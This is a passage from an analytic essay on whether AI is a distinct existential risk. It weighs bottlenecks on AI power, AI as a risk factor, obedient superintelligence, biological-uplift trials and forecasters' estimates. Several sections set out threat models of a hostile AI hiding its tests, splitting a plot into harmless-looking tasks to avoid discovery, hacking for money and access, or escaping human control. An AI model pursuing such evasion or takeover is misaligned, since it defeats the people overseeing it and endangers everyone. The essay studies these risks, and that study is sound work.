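Thinking alone seldom shows whether a new drug, engine or weapon will work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. A computer can simulate chess perfectly, so AlphaZero's mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. New drugs and economic policies also have to be tested on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

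The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because their software learned too little from each hour of driving, and future systems could learn more. The comparison leaves out the 16 years a teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. But it does show that learning to drive doesn't inherently require as much driving practice as today's software needs.

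Learning more from each experiment doesn't make the experiment faster. If researchers want to know whether a drug is safe after a year of use, somebody has to take it for a year. Thorstad uses a rule from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show how much such steps limit the speed of the whole process. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

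The same rule applies to a research project. If the project now takes T years, f is the share of that time people spend thinking, and AI thinks k times faster, it will take:

T × [(1 − f) + f/k]

The table applies this formula to a ten-year project when AI does the thinking a thousand times faster.

| Share of the time spent thinking | New length of the project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years |
| 90% | 1 year |
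| 99% | 40 days |

The middle row shows why a bottleneck may not be very reassuring. Physical work removes 99% of the potential speed-up in that row, yet research still goes ten times faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same tenfold increase in a thought experiment, in which advances like those of the last century arrive within a decade. The last century's advances included penicillin, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb.

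Running many experiments at once would save time, though not in proportion to the equipment added. *Import AI 463* (Jack Clark, 2026) describes an NVIDIA project in which AI agents improved the skills of real robots. As the researchers added robots, they ran into infrastructure problems, and the work did not simply divide among the machines.

A hostile AI could ignore the ethical rules that slow human researchers, but it would have to hide its tests. It would also need fewer tests if it used existing weapons. The need for experiments therefore limits its ability to invent new means of attack more than its ability to switch between known ones.

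### Materials, machines and cooperation

Knowing how to make something is different from having the means to make it. By the early 1940s physicists understood the basic principles of an atomic bomb, but the United States still needed more than 100,000 workers and enormous factories to build one. The writer Kevin Kelly argues more generally that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Resources still limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that treaties and inspections have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best systems within months. This makes it harder to stop people from building dangerous AI, but an AI would still have to obtain enriched uranium to build a bomb.

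Different methods need very different resources. RAND's scenario for overheating the Earth would need a huge chemical industry, while a pathogen might need only a laboratory. A system that could choose its method would look for the workable one with the fewest obstacles, so shortages would protect people only if they affected every workable method.

Cooperation may be harder to get than materials, because people can notice what they are helping with. Suppose that each contractor working on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. With 100 contractors, the chance that nobody reports anything is:

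0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

With 1,000 contractors, the chance that the plan stays hidden falls to less than 1%. Large plans are still harder to hide than small ones, even though an AI could lower the risk of discovery by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks, and the authorities might ignore a vague warning.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list capability, access and persistence among the conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. They warn that exceptional performance on an intellectual task is not evidence for every step on the path to extinction. They also point out that people can lose control of a system that doesn't surpass them at everything, if they use it widely enough or let it make important decisions. People might therefore supply the resources an AI lacks.

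### How quickly would people hand over power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that would happen slowly. They argue that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that greater capability doesn't automatically bring power. In Irving Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their view, people and organisations would remain mostly in control of advanced AI, and controlling it would make up a growing share of human work.

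The AI Futures Project finds this distinction more confusing than helpful. Its reply cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a partly joking paper that uses the usual objections to "superintelligence" to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, which makes a long, thin snake hard to compare with a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless. It doesn't answer the point about power, because a system could be far more intelligent than its owners and still depend on them for electricity.

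Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

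Their evidence about AI comes largely from its use in high-stakes decisions. They listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

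The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor note, however, that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours involved its use.

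Hours of use may be the wrong measure here, since an official can get advice on a major decision in a few minutes. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and if those three adopted AI quickly, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would make little difference. Clark repeats a warning from the legal scholar Matthew Tokson, which applies to both sides, that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies will develop and how others will use them.

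Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond only if an AI has to wait for people to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting. Their case for safety therefore rests on their view that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and on making society better at withstanding attacks. If they are wrong about control, slow adoption would help against a system that needed companies to connect it to factories and weapons first, but it would not stop one that broke into computers or stole money.

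Institutions could also prove more durable than the forecasts assume, since even a slow and inefficient government can be hard to overthrow. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock predictions that AGI will dissolve human institutions like an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent.

### Could one system outgrow everyone else?

An AI might overcome many of these obstacles if it improved itself quickly enough. Thorstad criticises the idea that Good's intelligence explosion would make AI systems hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and stresses how fast this growth would have to be. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, but less than 18 months in one of Bostrom's models.

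Accelerating growth often slows later. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite in 2026 if it continued to follow its past curve. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing at a lower rate than in 1960.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow down too, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because companies made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with far more money and people.

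Harder research alone would not prevent an explosion, however. Let I be the intelligence of AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that the amount of research they do is proportional to I. Let the research needed for each 1% improvement be proportional to I^β, where β measures how quickly the work gets harder. If intelligence starts out growing at 100% a year, its growth rate at any later time is I/I^β, so:

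dI/dt = I × (I/I^β) = I^(2 − β)

| β | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 4.3 years | 61 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 999 years |

Research gets harder in every row, but growth slows only if β is greater than 1. In the first row, intelligence would become infinite after two years, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow its growth before then.

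The history of chips can support either side. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, rising roughly three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each improvement rose only eighteenfold. That gives a β of about 0.2, low enough for an explosion. But Thorstad argues that intelligence has not risen in line with transistor counts, because if it had, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. If chess ratings are a better guide, each gain of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the last, and difficulty rises faster than in any row of the table.

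The philosopher David Chalmers defended the more optimistic assumption by pointing to Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability than the average person's led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also seems to confuse intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have done what he did.

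People who expect rapid growth also expect many more researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems do more of the research. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people may soon be able to build a system that can develop its own successor. In the model above, more researchers would speed up growth at first, but it would still slow later if β were greater than 1. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because redesigning software doesn't remove the obstacles outside the software.

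The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky. He accepts that machines could make the world economy grow much faster, perhaps doubling every month or even every week, but he doubts that one system could leave everyone else behind. He argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements that different groups make and then copy, buy or learn from one another. Farming and industry both made growth much faster, but neither allowed one small group to outgrow the rest of the world.

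How soon one AI project could match the economic capacity of the rest of the world depends heavily on how much others can copy from it. Suppose the project begins with 0.1% of the world's capacity and doubles every month. If everyone else doubles every 15 years, the project catches up with them in about ten months. If everyone else doubles every two months because they can buy or copy most of its advances, catching up takes 20 months. If they double every 1.1 months, it takes about nine years.

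Hanson's objection works well against a takeover by one small project, but less well against Karnofsky's scenario, in which many AI systems with the wrong goals cooperate. The whole economy could grow together and still pass out of human control.

Thorstad's objection also does not rule out danger from slower or smaller gains in intelligence. The table shows much less disagreement about tenfold growth than about thousandfold growth, and Thorstad grants that the growing difficulty of research may not severely threaten modest advances beyond current knowledge. The generality argument requires systems that can find several ways past human defences, and they may not need to be a thousand times more intelligent than us to do so. The AI Futures Project compares gradual growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but would still be dangerous to ski down.

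### How general are current AI systems?

Kelly thinks that humans don't have general-purpose minds and that AI systems won't either. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss a related objection, that intelligence is only a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks. They reply that a machine that mastered all our rules of thumb would still be dangerous. That seems right, because separate skills can be enough to do harm, as when a burglar can pick locks, climb walls and forge keys. The danger therefore depends on how many useful skills current systems have and whether they can learn others.

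Mathematics is one of the strongest fields for AI systems. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, enough for a gold medal. Mathematicians have since used AI on research problems too. But a computer can work on mathematics without equipment, and a reader or another program can check the proof, advantages that few practical problems share.

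Software is nearly as convenient, because running a program shows whether it works. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, and that Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied any of it. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

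A better test of generality is whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, a definition Thorstad offers as one way to make intelligence measurable. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved about 5% of them. By December an early version of the company's o3 had solved about 76%, and newer systems do better. But the puzzles stay the same while the solver thinks, so they don't test how well a system deals with a computer network or a human opponent that responds to each move.

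Cyber attacks test this more demanding ability. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had to deal with real computers belonging to a company that was not part of their test. Hacking also avoids several of the limits discussed above, because an attacker needs no factory, can test ideas quickly and can copy a successful program almost for free. Hacking is therefore a plausible way for an AI to get round other defences, by stealing money, information or access to machines.

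AI's abilities are more uneven in physical work. Clark's example shows that AI agents can already help real robots improve, but it doesn't show that robots could maintain a power station or make advanced chips. Robots wear out, and a new skill can be used only where there are suitable machines. If AI systems remain weak at physical work, they will still need people, even if they surpass humans at everything done on a screen.

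Good test results can also exaggerate a system's effect on the world. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. He also points to a gap between what a system can sometimes do and what it can do reliably. If a system gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes the task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Small improvements in reliability could therefore suddenly make long tasks practical. The ability to notice and correct mistakes would raise both success rates.

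### Enough breadth to get round each defence

For the argument that AI belongs in a separate class to hold, a system would need at least one workable way past each defence that people could put in front of it, but it would not need to be able to do everything. A system that could write computer viruses and design viruses that infect people would not be safer because it was bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing novels.

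But having many methods doesn't help if they all depend on the same missing ability. Defenders have to block every workable route, though a route is workable only if the attacker can complete every necessary step. If no AI can keep its hardware running without people, for example, then an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too, however broad its skills in mathematics and software. Such a plan could succeed only if the AI's goals didn't require it to survive.

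Engineering cannot remove the limits set by chaos and computational difficulty. These limits rule out perfect plans but still allow good enough ones. The other limits change with circumstances. Faster learning reduces the number of experiments needed, money buys materials, companies adopt what is profitable, and more capable robots reduce the need for human workers. Slower growth delays these changes but doesn't prevent them.

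Such limits differ from those on the older hazards because they can disappear over time. A delay doesn't help an ordinary epidemic that is running out of people to infect. But an AI might be harmless today because it has no robots, and dangerous in 20 years because people have built millions of them. For as long as an AI lacks an ability it needs to do harm, that lack protects people as effectively as a law of nature would. During those years people could discover that the system had the wrong goals, keep some essential machines out of its reach, or decide not to build the robots.

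## Is AI a separate risk, or does it make the other risks worse?

An AI system without robots or factories could still make existing dangers worse, because people already have the weapons, laboratories and armies that it lacks. Some writers therefore think AI belongs on the list of existential risks mainly as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely or more severe without directly causing them. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

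If AI only made the other risks worse, the case for a separate class would be much weaker. The damage would still come from blast, infection or heat, and the limits on those would still apply. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, p = c × g × e, AI might double the chance that a nuclear war starts (c), but a low chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone (e) would still keep the risk of extinction (p) small.

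### How present-day AI could worsen other risks

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how existing AI could contribute to each of the major hazards, even if no one ever builds AGI. Most of these routes involve AI's effects on power and information.

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's scheme, rivalry between governments has the widest effects. If the United States and China treat AI as a race, they may find it harder to cooperate on anything else and have less money and attention for other dangers. Tension between nuclear-armed states makes a first strike more likely. It could also lead governments to develop biological weapons and rush AI developers into neglecting safety, which would raise the risk from AGI itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include cyber attacks under this rivalry because they think hacking adds to existential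 risk mainly by damaging relations between states.

AI also affects what people believe. Social media companies use it to choose posts that hold people's attention, which tends to favour anger and falsehood. False claims about vaccines spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in a deadlier one they might persuade people to refuse quarantine or vaccination. A local outbreak would then be more likely to become global, which would raise g in the formula. False claims could also delay action on climate change. Convincing fake videos worsen the problem, partly because politicians can dismiss real footage of themselves as fake.

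Large technology companies can also make it harder for governments to act. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that lobbying by such companies could weaken political responses to existential risks.

Some routes matter much less than others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but people emit more than 100 million times as much each year by burning fossil fuels. They also note that the technology industry produced 3 to 3.6% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, but this includes phones and computers people would have used without AI. They found no particular effect on the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids, beyond the general one that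 a divided world responds badly to any emergency.

Surveillance fits the idea of a risk factor less well. A repressive government might use AI to watch everyone and crush all opposition, making its rule permanent. That would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. AI would be the main tool, and no older hazard would be needed.

The paper shows that these routes are plausible, but not how much risk each one adds. Its diagram links tension between states to five of the six sources of risk, and state surveillance to only one, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call conclusions from such counts "speculative at best". To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know what would have happened without it, since false stories about vaccines and arms races between great powers both existed long before social media and AI.

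### Sudden takeover or gradual collapse

Small harms from AI might also combine into an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly.

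Kasirzadeh explains the slower route with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a fault in a widely used AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. Other systems react and make it larger. Past a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

Her main example is set in 2040. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into important networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens closely, and few citizens trust their government. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Order is hard to restore because people don't believe official information. Faults in AI systems spread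 to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses.

No AI in this scenario needs a goal of its own or the ability to do everything a person can. Wars and failing infrastructure cause most of the damage at the end, so for much of the scenario AI acts as a risk factor, making other risks worse.

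A simple model shows why gradual weakening could matter. Suppose that every year brings one major shock of random size, that larger shocks are exponentially rarer, and that society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience, R. The chance of collapse in any year is then:

exp(−R)

If R is 7, the chance is about 0.09% a year, or 9% over a century. If accumulated damage lowers R to 5, the chance rises to 0.67% a year, or 49% over a century, even though the shocks are no larger.

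But people also repair damage. They fix insecure software, retrain for new jobs and pass laws after scandals. If they repair damage as fast as new problems appear, R stays at 7 and the damage doesn't accumulate. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the slow route includes partial recoveries, but she assumes the overall trend is downwards. She suggests testing the hypothesis with simulations and watching for signs that societies are nearing a threshold. Until someone does this, the hypothesis describes a possible course of events without showing that the world is on it.

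Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. A worldwide collapse might be different, but the accumulative hypothesis still needs a reason why survivors could never rebuild.

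If Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is right, AI looks more like the older hazards than most accounts suggest. She compares the slow route with the build-up of greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons. Only her decisive route has the feature that is supposed to set AI apart, which is that a superintelligence that acquires more computers becomes better at acquiring still more, whereas predators are held in check when they run out of prey.

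### A superintelligence that obeys

In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the debate pays too much attention to whether a superintelligence would escape human control. People who find such an escape implausible often conclude that there is no existential risk. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power a superintelligence would give to whoever used it, so keeping it under human control would not remove the danger.

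Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a highly lethal virus and help release it. AI companies could train their systems to refuse, but armed forces and some open-source developers would want systems without such limits, and limits can be cheap to remove. He cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model, which made it far more helpful with dangerous requests about pandemic pathogens.

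He also doubts that anyone could build a system that discovers only safe truths. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine and electronics possible, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A system that understood nature much better than we do would presumably find more knowledge of both kinds.

Nielsen's argument depends on whether a "recipe for ruin" is possible, his term for a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. The idea is a more extreme version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which the technology that ruins civilisation may be expensive and difficult to make. Nobody knows of such a recipe, though Nielsen thinks mirror bacteria or an engineered virus might lead to one.

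If a recipe exists and each person who can use it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the danger depends on how many people have access.

| People with access | Chance that someone uses it in a given year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Every AI in this example does exactly what its user wants. Perfect obedience doesn't help, because the danger comes from the users.

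Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people would defend themselves in other ways, such as by controlling laboratory equipment, checking orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to help the police. He agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has usually worked. Fire, for example, is cheap and destructive, and people live with it, although the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. But defences against fire developed over thousands of years, and he fears that a superintelligence could uncover new dangers much faster than institutions could adapt.

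Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave another reply. He argued that if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world, it could stop others from building dangerous technology, so what would matter most is whether it had the right goals. Nielsen accepts that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right goals, can help with safety. But he objects that it also makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. ChatGPT, for example, owed part of its success to a technique that safety researchers had developed to make models behave as people wanted.

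Nielsen admits that he can't prove that a recipe for ruin exists, and describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who had the opposite intuition. If such a recipe exists, human scientists might eventually find it without AI. AI would then be a risk factor, because it would lead to the recipe being found sooner and let more people use it.

An obedient superintelligence that could act in the physical world could go further, hunting down survivors for a lone attacker who could not do so himself. The generality argument would then apply even though the AI had no harmful goal of its own and never escaped control.

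### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

Researchers have begun to measure one of these routes, the help that AI gives to people without biological training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

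AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

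In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but it counts against a very large effect.

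Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do delicate work teaches more than reading about it. As the weeks passed, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial may make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to complete a whole project, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could make a virus on their own. But the models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Trained scientists may also benefit more than novices, since they know what to ask and can spot wrong answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say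 that no funder had authority over the design.

AI seems to help novices much more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on digital biology problems relevant to security. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, whereas the effect in the laboratory was small. For now, a lack of physical skill seems to limit what novices can do with good information.

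AI companies use similar studies to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Many promise to take extra precautions if a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons passes a set threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares the human studies so far. Two trials from 2024 found no significant help. Two laboratory pilots in 2025 had only eight and ten participants, too few to show much. A later trial reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved results 1.7-fold and the more capable Claude Opus 4 about 2.5-fold. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold.

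A developer may also ask only whether its new model is more dangerous than the models people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much the company's Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, would help a novice plan a biological attack. Reflection warns that the trial was not statistically significant, covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work.

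Comparing each model with its rivals can hide a gradual rise in risk. If every new model gives 10% more help than the last, each release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the help is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

None of these studies measures the risk of extinction. They are mainly relevant to c, because if novices were more capable, more people would be able to start a catastrophe.

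### Counting the same risk twice

If someone uses AI to create a pandemic, the disaster belongs under both headings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI, and that one percentage point of each is the same set of cases, in which AI helps someone make the pathogen. If there is no other overlap, the total is:

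3% + 10% − 1% = 12%

Adding the two estimates without subtracting the overlap gives 13%, which is too high. Anyone who gives each hazard a single number, as Ord does, has to decide where to count the shared cases.

| Where the shared cases go | Engineered pandemics | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Under pandemics | 3% | 9% | 12% |

The choice doesn't change the total, and here it barely changes the comparison. It would matter much more if most of AI's 10% came from AI making other hazards worse. If eight of those ten percentage points were shared with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, AI could appear as the largest risk at 10% or as a minor one at 2%.

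Neither version measures how much danger AI adds, because some of the attackers might have succeeded without it. Suppose they would have done so in 0.4 of the shared percentage point. The risk in a world without AI would then be 2.4%, which is the 2% that never involved AI plus the 0.4% that didn't need it. AI would be responsible for the difference between 12% and 2.4%, or 9.6 percentage points. This is a better measure of a risk factor than the number of catastrophes involving it, but it requires estimating what would happen without AI.

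### Could AI lower the other risks?

The difference between the two worlds could also be smaller than this, or even negative, because AI might prevent some catastrophes. It might speed up vaccine development, detect outbreaks earlier or help governments check that others are keeping to a treaty. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could do a great deal to reduce existential risk, but they deliberately concentrate on its harmful effects, so their diagram cannot show whether AI makes the other hazards worse on balance.

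This possible benefit is one reason Bostrom and Yudkowsky care about the order in which technologies arrive. "Differential technological development", a term Nielsen traces to Bostrom's 2002 paper, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the idea to AI and advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual molecules. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence, whereas a safe superintelligence that came first could help them deal with nanotechnology.

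Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 10% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is:

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

If superintelligence comes first and, once people have survived it, removes all danger from nanotechnology, the chance of surviving both is 90%. But this assumes that the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology came first and people used the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 5%, the chance of surviving both would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3%, and having superintelligence first would no longer be safer.

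Yudkowsky argued in a 2006 chapter that a technology that produced much more powerful computers could instead make the later arrival of superintelligence more dangerous. Such computers would make it easier to build AI by brute force, without understanding how it works, but not correspondingly easier to build AI that is safe.

### Yearly risk and the risk of a single transition

Bostrom's reasoning treats superintelligence as a danger that people face once. Many of the older hazards are different, because they threaten people for as long as they remain possible. A year without a nuclear war doesn't make the next year safe. If a hazard has a chance r of causing an existential catastrophe each year, the chance that it does so within t years is:

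1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

If the yearly risk stays at 0.1%, the total risk is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Even a small yearly risk therefore adds up to a large total risk unless people eventually reduce it.

The risk from superintelligence might be concentrated in the period when people first build it, rather than recurring every year. If that period went well, a friendly superintelligence could help prevent both later AI disasters and those from older risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. A one-time risk of 10% is about as large as a yearly risk of 0.1% over 105 years, so which is worse depends on how far ahead one looks.

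It also means that waiting has a cost. Let s be the risk of the transition, and suppose that afterwards a superintelligence removes all other existential risks. If people wait T years before building it, their chance of surviving is:

(1 − r)ᵀ × (1 − s)

Suppose the other risks have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and building a superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing so but would otherwise eliminate those risks. Building it immediately gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. Waiting ten years without making AI safer lowers that chance to 89.1%, so a delay improves the odds only if it brings the risk from AI below about 9.1%. If a superintelligence would only halve the other risks, waiting would lower the chance of survival by about half as much, and a smaller improvement in AI safety would justify it.

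Unlike a nuclear war or a pandemic, AI could make the world safer from other hazards. But the calculation holds only if AI is a one-time risk. In Kasirzadeh's slower route, the danger grows as damage accumulates. In Nielsen's argument, it continues for as long as people can use obedient systems to destroy one another. If a superintelligence removed the older yearly risk of 0.1% but its human users created a new one of 0.2%, people could come through the transition safely and still face twice the yearly risk they had before.

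## Do probability estimates and the evidence behind them set AI apart?

Those calculations used invented risks, but researchers and forecasters have also tried to estimate the real ones. Their estimates would support putting AI in a separate class only if they rested on good evidence and showed that an AI catastrophe is more likely than others to be total or permanent.

### Ord's odds

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

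| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

By "unaligned AI" Ord meant misaligned AGI. His total for all hazards, including some that are not in the table, was 1 in 6.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. With that margin, his estimate for AI runs from about 3% to 30%, and the one for engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%. Because these ranges overlap, his figures don't firmly place AI above engineered pandemics. AI still ranks above nuclear war and climate change, since its lowest figure is about 11 times the highest for either.

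In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He did not give a new set of odds.

### The 2022 tournament

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another with written arguments. About half were superforecasters, whose record of accuracy comes mostly from short-term predictions about politics and economics. The others were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons.

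Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so for distant dates the Institute used reciprocal scoring. This method rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. It gives them a reason to think hard about other people's arguments, but it could also favour conventional opinions.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000. The Institute and Rose Hadshar later compared the forecasts for AI with those for other hazards. The table shows the median estimates for 2100, with the extinction estimate divided by the catastrophe estimate in the last column.

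| Cause | Who made the forecast | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
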